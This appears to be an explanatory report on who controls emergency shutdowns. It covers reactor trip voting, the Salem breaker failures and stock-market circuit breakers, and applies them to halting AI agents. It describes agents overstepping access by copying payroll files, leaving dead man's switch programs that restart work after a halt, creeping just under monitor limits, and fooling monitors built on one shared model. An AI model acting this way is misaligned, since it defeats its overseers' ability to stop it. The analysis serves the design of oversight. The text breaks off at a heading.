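# Automated, centralised and distributed control of shutdown mechanisms

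## What a shutdown mechanism is and three ways to control it

A shutdown mechanism is a means of stopping a system in an emergency. Examples include the red button at the foot of an escalator, the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange after a steep fall in prices, and a government's power to order a network shut down. Each has a trigger, which is the event or decision that starts the shutdown. Designers have to decide whether a fixed rule, a single authority, or several people or bodies together will control the trigger. This choice has become pressing for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and then carry it out with tools such as a file system or a browser. Emergency stops of AI systems are still rare, and most experience with shutdown mechanisms comes from older machines and institutions.

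Suppose a company sets an AI agent to tidy its customer records, and at 3 a.m. the agent begins copying payroll files it has no right to open. Under automated control, a rule written months earlier disables the agent's password if it copies more than a hundred files from outside its own folder within a minute, so nobody has to be awake to stop it. Under centralised control, an alarm alerts the head of security, who reads the log and decides whether to cut the agent off. Under distributed control, the decision belongs to five holders who do not answer to one another, including the head of security, the payroll office and the firm that hosts the servers. The company may let any one of the five cut the agent off alone, or require three of them to agree first.

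### Four steps

A shutdown has four steps. Someone or something notices the danger (detection), decides whether to stop (decision), carries out the stop (execution), and later decides whether and how the system may run again (restart). Computer-security teams follow a similar sequence, which a speaker's abstract published by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

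The three arrangements differ mainly in who or what decides to shut the system down. In the payroll incident, all three can use the same file counter to raise the alarm and disable the same password to end the copying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) places understanding between detection and decision, but notes that automatic limits can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. A head of security who has just woken up will usually want to understand the problem before deciding.

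A system can therefore be automated at one step and centralised at another. Calling a whole system "automated" usually means only that its decision step is automated. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes that, in tests of AI agents, people write the stopping conditions, software applies them and halts the run without asking for approval, and people then decide whether testing may resume. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a different mix on railways, where any passenger may raise the alarm, while drivers and controllers check it and coordinate the halt with the other trains on the line.

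Restart gets the least attention. Perez, a legal scholar, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found none that fully specified when a halted system may resume. Restart needs its own safeguards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an incident but may leave the AI system in existence, from threat neutralisation, which must end the system's capacity to operate freely before recovery begins. In Lu's design, people check the configuration and review any saved state they plan to reuse before restarting, because instructions left by an agent could set the same work going again.

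### Three arrangements

Under *automated control*, a rule that people wrote in advance triggers the shutdown, and no one decides at the time. Under *centralised control*, one person, company or agency decides whether to stop. A ministry with thousands of staff still counts as one holder of control if it acts by a single order. Under *distributed control*, several independent holders share the decision. Independence is easy to fake. For example, five managers who all take instructions from the same director are closer to one holder than to five.

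Distributed control follows a k-of-n rule, under which the system stops when at least k of n holders (or sensors) call for it. It has two forms. If k is 1, any one of them can stop the system, and if k is larger, several must agree. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a study of emergency powers on blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep in common), Elem and Talmon (2026) put both forms in one class when a fixed set of key-holders has the power. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to measure how concentrated authority is. An analysis of what goes wrong has to treat the two forms separately, because requiring several holders to agree makes needless stops less likely but makes it more likely that the system keeps running when it should stop.

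Control of a shutdown mechanism can fail in two ways. In a *missed stop*, a system that should have been stopped keeps running or is stopped too late. In a *false stop*, someone halts a system that didn't pose enough danger to justify it. If any one of the five holders can cut off the payroll agent, one nervous holder can cause a false stop, but a missed stop requires all five to be unavailable or mistaken. If three must agree, a false stop requires three mistaken holders, but the agent goes on copying if any three of the five can't be reached. Reactor designers quantify this trade-off when they choose how many sensors must agree to trigger a shutdown.

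This reasoning assumes that people who have the power to stop a machine will use it, and sometimes they don't. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and although two people briefly pulled at him, nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. In theory, a button that anyone can press is the arrangement least likely to result in a missed stop. One case shows little about bystanders in general, and Perez also cites a study of camera footage in which somebody stepped in at nine of ten public conflicts. Publicity seems to help. The transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second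 rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

Giving the power to a single trained person doesn't guarantee that they will use it either. Airline pilots are required to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

False stops also do damage. An escalator that stops suddenly can throw its riders, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, long avoided advertising its stop buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. A sudden stop is more dangerous in a chemical plant, because it can release heat and pressure that the running process kept under control. Operators have to shut the plant down in a set order, so "if in doubt, stop" is poor advice unless someone has worked out how to stop safely.

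Designers also have to decide what a system does when nobody acts. Most systems keep running, but one with a *default stop* shuts down unless someone acts to keep it running. A familiar example is the dead man's switch on a train. The driver holds down a handle or pedal, and if the driver faints and lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. The switch failed near Sydney in 2003, when a driver died of a heart attack at the controls, his slumped body kept the pedal down, and the train crashed. Many railways now add a vigilance device, which sounds a signal at intervals and brakes the train if the driver does not respond.

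A default stop can be combined with automated, centralised or distributed control. For example, the payroll agent's password could expire every hour unless an automatic check, the head of security, or three of the five holders renew it. With a default stop, inattention leads to an unnecessary shutdown rather than a failure to shut down when needed.

### Six criteria

*Predictability* is how well the people affected can tell beforehand when the system will stop. Staff who know the hundred-file rule know that an agent copying sixty files a minute will keep its password. *Rigidity* is the inability to depart from a rule or procedure in a case nobody foresaw. The same rule cuts off a legitimate overnight backup and lets an agent steal ninety files a minute all night.

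Both arise because a fixed rule responds only to its stated condition, so staff can rely on it, but it makes no allowance for the backup. A better condition can reduce the harm. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) on agents that gradually cross a limit in small, reasonable-looking steps, in which an automatic monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps ahead. But a condition subtle enough to catch this drift is presumably also harder for staff to predict. Human procedures can be rigid too. For example, a rule that three holders must agree doesn't work when three of them are on the same flight.

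*Speed* is the time from the first sign of danger to the moment the system stops. Perez imagines an agent that has access to an investment account and sells the owner's holdings faster than the owner can read the confirmations. The owner has the right to stop the agent but can't act in time.

*Capture* means that the power to stop, or to block a stop, comes to serve its holder, an outside interest or an attacker. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker can also target the person in charge or impersonate them. Perez reports a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display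 name to match the owner's.

*Representativeness* is how far those who stand to lose from a shutdown, or from the lack of one, have a say in it. In a refinery, the workers nearest the pipes are the most likely to be burned, yet US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and leaves other employees the right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave employees a say by requiring refineries to let any of them recommend a shutdown, though the operator in charge of the unit still gives the order.

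*Cost* covers the damage that stops do, the price of the equipment and staff, and the *standing cost* of having the power to stop a system, even if nobody ever uses it. Elem and Talmon observe that people may trust and value a blockchain less merely because somebody could freeze it, and they combine this cost with the expected losses from attacks in one model. The payroll company would bear a small standing cost if clients took their records elsewhere on learning that an outside firm could switch off the company's systems.

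### Why an AI service has no single plug

So far the payroll agent has had one password, and cutting it off has been easy. This is realistic for a system in one place. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", and could work by pulling a plug or blocking the internet connection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats shutdown as relatively straightforward as long as the AI systems stay inside data centres.

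An ordinary AI agent, however, is at least two things. A model produces text, including requests such as "copy this file". A separate program, often known as the harness, passes those requests to the tools that carry them out. The two usually run on servers that belong to different companies. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system, and at each of them something may carry on:

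| Where the halt falls | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| The program's access to a tool or service | The program, by another tool or route | Company using the agent |
| The server running the program | A fresh copy of the program elsewhere | Company using the agent, or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests to tools already sent | Model provider |
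| The processors underneath | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Effects outside the building; the logs may be lost | Utility or data centre |

The agent may also have handed work to other agents or scheduled it for later. Lu describes a program configured to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. People who want to stop the agent must first disable this dead man's switch. Lu proposes keeping a record, out of the agent's reach, of everything each agent starts, cancelling all of it together, and having an independent checker confirm that nothing is still running. These steps don't retrieve payroll files that have already left the company.

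How serious the problem is depends on whether anyone can find the program and its accounts. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted by USA Today, says that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model if the first stops answering. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. Perez is less pessimistic, arguing that the harness is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. Both can be right, because Perez's measures suit an agent whose owner is known and cooperative, while Nguyen is worried about one that nobody can locate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers the extreme case of models that run across a peer-to-peer network of many people's machines, with no obvious point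 at which to intervene. Today's large models, even those that anyone may download, still need specialised computing to run at scale, and most of that sits in central clusters.

Who decides on a shutdown is therefore a separate question from what it cuts off. An AI service spread over a thousand machines can be under centralised control if one person's order reaches them all. What is cut off depends partly on the shutdown's *scope*, which can range from one account or agent to a whole network. Elem and Talmon treat scope and authority as independent dimensions because a single key-holder may be able to freeze one account or an entire chain. Scope also affects whether anyone is willing to order a shutdown. Vermeer pointed out that switching off a data centre halts every other customer's work in it, and that a company has little reason to do this if it would face claims for acting but none for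 holding back.

The authority to stop a system and the technical means of stopping it can also belong to different people. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element depended on the kind of harm. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody could mostly have intervened but lacked clear authority, while in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, the technical capacity was mostly missing. This finding about what was missing rests on the models' judgement of what might have happened, so it deserves less weight than the 80% figure.

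## Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors by voting sensors

In a nuclear reactor, splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows or stops this chain reaction. An emergency shutdown, called a trip or scram, inserts all the rods at once. This is normally automated control, since the reactor trips under a fixed rule, but the rule counts votes from several sensors. The same arithmetic applies when the voters are workers on an assembly line or states that share keys.

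### From a sensor to the falling rods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains the mechanism in its training manuals. *Reactor Protection System* (2008) covers a Combustion Engineering design, and the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009) covers a Westinghouse one. In both designs, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, which make the steam that drives the turbine.

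Instruments track quantities that warn of damage to the fuel or the cooling system. The Combustion Engineering design has ten kinds of trip, for dangers such as excessive power, weak coolant flow or too little water in a steam generator. Each quantity has a setpoint, the value at which an instrument signals for a trip. The Westinghouse manual gives a setpoint of 2,385 pounds per square inch, or about 164 bar, for high coolant pressure. Some trips occur before the dangerous quantity has changed much. The Combustion Engineering reactor, for example, trips when its turbine stops taking steam, well before the pressure inside the reactor reaches its setpoint.

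Four separate channels usually measure each quantity. In the Westinghouse design, each channel has its own power source, and its cables take their own route through the building. When a reading reaches the setpoint, an electronic switch in that channel turns off. A logic circuit shuts down the reactor if two of the four switches for the same quantity have turned off. The NRC manual gives the example of a steam generator leaking into the containment building. Channel A registers high pressure in the building, and channel C registers low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor keeps running because the two readings are of different quantities. It shuts down when channel D also registers low pressure in the steam generator.

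Once two channels signal a shutdown, the logic circuit cuts the current to the coils that hold the trip breakers closed. These breakers are large switches on the power supply to the mechanisms that hold the rods above the core. The Westinghouse design has two breakers in series, each with its own logic circuit, and opening either one makes all the rods fall. Requiring two channels keeps one faulty sensor from shutting down the reactor, and the rods still fall if one breaker sticks closed.

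The arrangement is also a default stop, because the rods stay up only while current flows. If the whole protection system loses power, the reactor trips. Operators can also open the breakers with a manual trip switch, without waiting for the sensors.

A fixed rule can adapt somewhat to circumstances. In the Combustion Engineering design, the limit on power stays about 10 percentage points above the current level, up to a maximum of 106.5%. When operators raise the power from 20%, an alarm sounds at 26%, and they have to press buttons to move the limit from 30% to 40%. When power falls, the limit drops automatically, so only loosening the protection takes a deliberate act.

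### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each channel misses a real danger with probability q and raises a false alarm with probability r during some period of normal running, and that the channels fail independently. Under a k-of-n rule, the system misses a danger when fewer than k channels respond, which means that at least n − k + 1 of them have failed to notice it. It stops falsely when at least k channels raise false alarms together. With C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j channels out of n, the probabilities are:

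- P(missed stop) = Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = n − k + 1 to n
- P(false stop) = Σ C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

Setting q = r = 0.01 gives these results:

| Rule | Missed stop | Value | False stop | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | q² | 0.0001 | 1 − (1 − r)² | 0.0199 |
| 2-of-2 | 1 − (1 − q)² | 0.0199 | r² | 0.0001 |
| 2-of-3 | 3q²(1 − q) + q³ | 0.0003 | 3r²(1 − r) + r³ | 0.0003 |
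| 2-of-4 | 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ | 0.000004 | 1 − (1 − r)⁴ − 4r(1 − r)³ | 0.0006 |

With two channels, designers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third channel makes both errors much rarer than with a single sensor. A fourth cuts missed stops by a further factor of about 75 but roughly doubles false stops, which is worthwhile if a missed stop could melt the core.

The two columns measure different things, because q applies to each real danger and r applies to a period of time. If that period is one week, a 1-of-2 system trips falsely about once a year and a 2-of-4 system about once every 32 years.

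The NRC manual justifies a fourth channel by the need to test channels while the reactor runs. In a 2-of-3 system, technicians set the channel under test to "trip", so an alarm from either of the other two stops the reactor. On the figures above, this raises the chance of a false stop from 0.0003 to 0.0199. In a 2-of-4 system, they can leave out the channel under test and still have a 2-of-3 system.

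The way the sensors are wired together also affects how often the system fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common layout called "one out of two taken twice", in which four sensors form two pairs and a trip needs at least one alarm from each pair. With the same q and r, this layout misses a danger with probability 0.0002, about fifty times as often as a 2-of-4 vote among the same sensors, because two failures in the same pair are enough to prevent a trip. Its chance of a false stop is 0.0004, slightly lower than that of the 2-of-4 vote.

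### When the channels fail together

All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. If one miss in ten instead had a cause that affected all four channels, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeated on each, the probability of a missed stop under the 2-of-4 rule would be about 0.001, some 250 times the figure in the table. Adding more channels would hardly reduce it, because the same mistake would disable those too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Bäckström, He and colleagues point out that it violates the independence assumption behind standard calculations of reactor safety.

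In February 1983 a common cause disabled both trip breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The NRC's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, describes two failures three days apart. On 22 February the reactor was at 20% power during startup when part of its electrical supply failed and the water level in its steam generators fell rapidly. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators responding to the falling water level tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

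Nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed. The staff investigated why the operators had intervened, then restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12% power, the water level fell too low and both breakers again stayed closed. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor. NRC inspectors arrived the next day, and their questions led the plant's owner to re-examine a computer printout and discover the first failure.

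Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment released a latch when its current stopped, and the shunt coil opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic signal operated only the undervoltage attachment, whose latch had jammed in both breakers. The manual switch operated both devices, so the operators were able to open the breakers through the shunt coils. The undervoltage attachments were meant to make the system fail safe by opening the breakers in a power cut, but this depended on the latches being free to move.

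In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) sent the NRC's commissioners the staff's findings on why the breakers failed. The latches had worn excessively, mainly from lack of lubrication and proper maintenance, and the plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. There had also been warnings at Salem's second unit, where a breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed to open in a real trip in January 1983. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the devices on Unit 1 while a Westinghouse representative watched, but their work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety. The breakers opened correctly on 20 February but failed two days later.

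The events did no damage, partly because the reactor was at low power. The NRC analysis estimated that each of the two events had a 0.0023 chance, or about 1 in 430, of damaging the core. This estimate assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, and it came from a general model that may have overstated the danger at low power.

Operators had some time to act. Dircks reported that in the most demanding accident of this kind, pressure would stay within design limits if operators stopped the turbine within about a minute and a half, even with the reactor still running. In a walk-through, the NRC's staff found that all the necessary actions took less than half a minute. Yet the control room had more than twelve different alarm sounds, against a recommended maximum of nine, and at least ten bulbs on the panel showing trip signals seemed to be burned out. One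 operator also questioned whether stopping the turbine was the right step. The manual trip worked twice, but these were poor conditions for relying on it.

### Repairs after Salem

The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983) set out changes for reactors across the country. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. Plants had to understand the cause of any unplanned shutdown before restarting, which Salem had failed to do. They also had to identify the parts that safety depended on, keep the manufacturers' advice on them up to date, and test them after maintenance. Reactors with this kind of trip breaker had to send the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well, so that one jammed latch could no longer prevent an automatic shutdown.

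A separate federal rule covers cases where the trip fails. The rule, as reproduced by the law library Chan Robles, requires every pressurised water reactor to have equipment that automatically starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. This equipment must be different in kind from the trip system and independent of it, from the sensors' output to the final device. Such diversity is the main defence against failures with a common cause, because two different mechanisms are less likely to share a defect than two copies of one.

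The changes seem to have worked for the breakers. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, which covers operating data from 1984 to 1995, reports that breaker problems no longer dominated the risk. It estimates the average probability that the automatic system would fail when needed at 0.000022, or about 1 in 45,000, with a plausible range from about 0.000006 to 0.000057. Failures of the whole system are too rare to count, so the estimate comes from a model that combines the failure rates of the system's parts.

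Common causes still made up about 95% of the total. Nearly half of the total came from the two circuit cards that pass the trip signal to the breakers. These cards were the largest remaining shared weakness after the designers dealt with the one in the breakers. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but staff found the fault before the reactor returned to power.

A manual trip bypasses these cards, and including operators' use of it lowered the estimated probability of failure by about 75%. The benefit depends heavily on the design. In its study of reactors by another maker, Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC (1998) assumed that operators would fail one time in a hundred. Including operators cut the estimated probability of failure by about 99% at plants of one design but by only 48% at plants of another. Presumably the manual trip in the second design shared more parts with the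 automatic one, so more failures would disable both.

### Bypasses and a shutdown that may have done harm

People in charge of a reactor can also switch off its protections, sometimes with good reason, since a trip designed for full power may be useless or misleading during start-up. In the Combustion Engineering design, a technician disables one channel's trip by turning a key. According to the NRC manual, someone with several keys could disable the same trip in several channels, so safety depends on rules that keep only one key available for each trip. Westinghouse built the restriction into the hardware of its reactors, which have two bypass breakers for use during tests. If someone tries to close both at once, both open.

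At Chernobyl in 1986, the staff disconnected the reactor's emergency cooling system before the test that ended in the explosion. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, this made no difference, because the system was not designed for such an accident and the explosion destroyed it. If so, the disconnection is evidence that operators can remove a protection, but it doesn't explain the disaster.

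The emergency shutdown itself may have contributed more. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a runaway rise in power sounded three seconds later. The control rods in this Soviet design had graphite sections at their lower ends, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Because water absorbs neutrons, removing it could briefly speed up the reaction there. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives two possible causes of the surge, this effect and water boiling in the core as the pumps slowed down. Either way, designers need to check what a shutdown does in the unusual conditions that are likely to prompt one.

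### The cost of an unplanned trip

Most trips are much less dramatic, but they cost money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays off for two days fails to deliver 48,000 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth about $1.9 million, not counting the cost of inspections and repairs. A trip also changes the plant's temperature and pressure quickly, and the plant then depends on its backup equipment working.

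Owners therefore have a strong interest in avoiding false stops, and have become good at it. American reactors now average fewer than one unplanned trip a year each, whereas Salem's Unit 1 tripped three times in six days in February 1983. With a failure rate of 1 in 45,000, a hundred reactors that each needed to trip once a year would have one failure of the automatic system in about 450 years. This record is unusually good for both false stops and failures to stop, and achieving it took standardised parts, decades of operating data and a regulator with the power to keep a plant shut.

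### Why a fixed rule suits a reactor

Reactors are close to ideal for automated control. Instruments can measure the danger directly as pressure, flow or power. Engineers know the physics well enough to calculate where damage begins and place the shutdown setpoint below it. Trouble can grow within seconds, which is too fast for a committee to respond and often too fast for an operator. A reactor can also be left reasonably safely with the rods in the core and water carrying heat away.

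The cooling is essential because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

AI agents can also do harm within seconds, which is a reason to automate at least some of their shutdowns. But nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous an agent's behaviour is. The payroll company in the earlier example counts copied files because it can, and hopes the count tracks theft. No established theory determines whether its limit should be a hundred files a minute or ten. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor missed one danger in twenty. The comparison is loose, but a reactor whose protection missed that share would never get a licence.

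An agent, or a person directing one, might also learn the limit and work just under it, whereas steam pressure doesn't adjust to avoid a setpoint. Several monitors would help less than expected from the 2-of-4 figures if they all ran on the same language model, since a disguise that fooled one would probably fool the others. It would be better to combine different kinds of check, such as a language model that reads the agent's messages and a simple counter on the file server.

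Whether an AI system has a safe stopped state depends on what it is doing. Halting a model during a laboratory test usually leaves nothing dangerous behind, but halting an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave the staff with neither the old database nor the new one. Fixed shutdown rules are most promising where the quantity is easy to measure and the stop is easy to reverse, as with a cap on spending or on the number of files an agent may open. Broader judgements, such as whether an agent is deceiving its owner, don't yet have anything like a setpoint.

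## Stock-market halts set by fixed rules

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which are fixed rules that halt trading after a steep move in prices. US exchanges have revised theirs repeatedly since 1988, often because trading had halted too readily or had failed to halt at all. The pressure inside a reactor doesn't depend on where engineers put the setpoint, but a circuit breaker's threshold can affect share prices, because traders know in advance how large a fall will halt the market and can sell before the halt.

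### The rules in force in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explains two kinds of halt in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The market-wide halt is based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. These 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

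The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, describes how a halt works. Before the market opens at 9:30 a.m., a central data service calculates the three index values that would cause a halt. It then checks the index every second and, when the index reaches one of those values, sends a message that every exchange acts on. After 15 minutes, the exchanges reopen each share with an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. Because the wait is fixed, traders know the reopening time to the second. Perez found that AI governance instruments lack this kind of restart rule.

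The other kind of halt covers a single share. The "limit up-limit down" rule forbids trades outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes. The band usually extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below that average, depending on the share and its price. If the price reaches the edge and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

### How exchanges arrived at 7, 13 and 20 per cent

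On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that the market had in effect halted itself through chaos and system failure, and that planned halts would be better. The thresholds have moved up and down ever since:

| Year approved | Falls that halt trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19% | One hour; two hours |
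| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then equal to about 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to one hour; up to two hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

The early rules set thresholds in points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. By January 1997, a 250-point fall was less than 4% of the Dow, down from 12% originally, although nobody had decided that a 4% fall should halt trading. Exchanges raised the thresholds that month, but by October the new 350-point threshold was only 4.5% of the Dow.

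The Dow fell that far on 27 October 1997, and trading stopped for the first time under the rules. Trading resumed after half an hour, but prices kept falling and reached the next threshold within 24 minutes. Because it was late in the day, the market closed until morning. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had run out, and noted that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. In this report's terms, it was a false stop. The industry also suspected that setting the thresholds so close together, with an early close at the second, had encouraged people to sell after the reopening.

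Exchanges responded with much wider thresholds, which led to the opposite failure. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for one cent. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the fall was less than 10%, and the rule also allowed no halt at that level after 2:30. At about 2:45, separate software at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading for five seconds in its S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the future value of the index. The slide ended at about the same time, though this doesn't prove that the pause ended it. The 2012 revision of the market-wide rule lowered the thresholds, shortened the halts and extended them later into the afternoon.

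### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide breaker responds to falling prices, so it can't be relied on to stop a single firm whose software has gone wrong. The SEC adopted a separate rule for such failures, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

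On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital showed what can happen without such controls. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new software for routing customers' orders, but a technician missed one of its eight servers, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter elsewhere in its system and didn't test whether the program still stopped.

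The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old program. When customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, the old program started and kept trading. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

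Between about 8:01 a.m. and the opening of the market, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program in an error message. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair this one while it traded. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those too.

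Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The loss was far larger than the penalty, so Knight already had ample reason to install better controls. Another part of the firm even had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies.

This case is perhaps the older example closest to a runaway AI agent, because the software acted within its permissions and much faster than its owners could understand what it was doing. An automatic limit on orders leaving the router would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find the fault. A similar limit would stop an AI agent that sends too many payments, but not one that sends a single, ordinary-looking payment to a thief.

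### Halts under stress in 2015 and 2016

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the prices of exchange-traded funds plunged through the price bands for single shares because traders lacked many of the prices they needed to value the funds. These funds trade like shares, but their value depends on what they hold. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 was already down by more than 5% before the market opened. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), safeguards against a crash delayed the opening of many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds didn't start trading at the open.

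The result was 1,278 trading halts. An SEC official quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that more than 80% involved exchange-traded products, and The TRADE puts the number of those products at 327. On those figures, each was halted at least three times on average. One safety rule had therefore helped to set off another, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, and none of the shares in that index depend on the NYSE to open. Exchanges later changed the starting price for the bands when a share opens without a trade, from the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes to the previous day's close.

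China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. A move of 5% in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Both thresholds were reached on 4 January and again on 7 January, which CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) describes as the shortest trading day in the market's 25 years. The authorities suspended the breaker the next day. Its thresholds were almost the same as the falls that had halted US trading in October 1997, and US exchanges had abandoned the thresholds that triggered those halts within six months.

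### The four halts of March 2020

After 1997, the US breaker didn't halt trading again for more than 22 years, until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in ten days. The index reached the 7% threshold at 9:34 a.m. on 9 March, at 9:35 a.m. on 12 March, one second after the opening on 16 March, and at 12:56 p.m. on 18 March. Prices fell further after each halt. The largest total fall in a day was 12.2%, on 16 March, which was short of the 13% threshold.

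The mechanism worked. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly each time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, because prices swung less after trading resumed. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and prices might have settled without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes over time between groups and finds more mixed effects. Just after trading reopened, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but people also traded more and bought shares that had fallen heavily. The study concludes that the halts helped overall.

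Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were necessary. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the data showed no obvious signs of market dysfunction, so the market "probably would have been fine" without them. If he is right, these were false stops, though they did fairly little harm because each lasted only 15 minutes.

The halt on 16 March is the hardest to defend. Most S&P 500 shares hadn't completed their opening auction, and investors had had all weekend to absorb the news. IFLR's *US market circuit breakers* quotes a critic who says it "makes no sense at all" to open a market with an auction, halt it at once and wait for another auction. The exchanges considered starting the rule at 9:45 or setting a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. They rejected both, partly because alarming news might break at 9:29 and partly because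 traders had learned how the existing rule worked.

### The magnet effect

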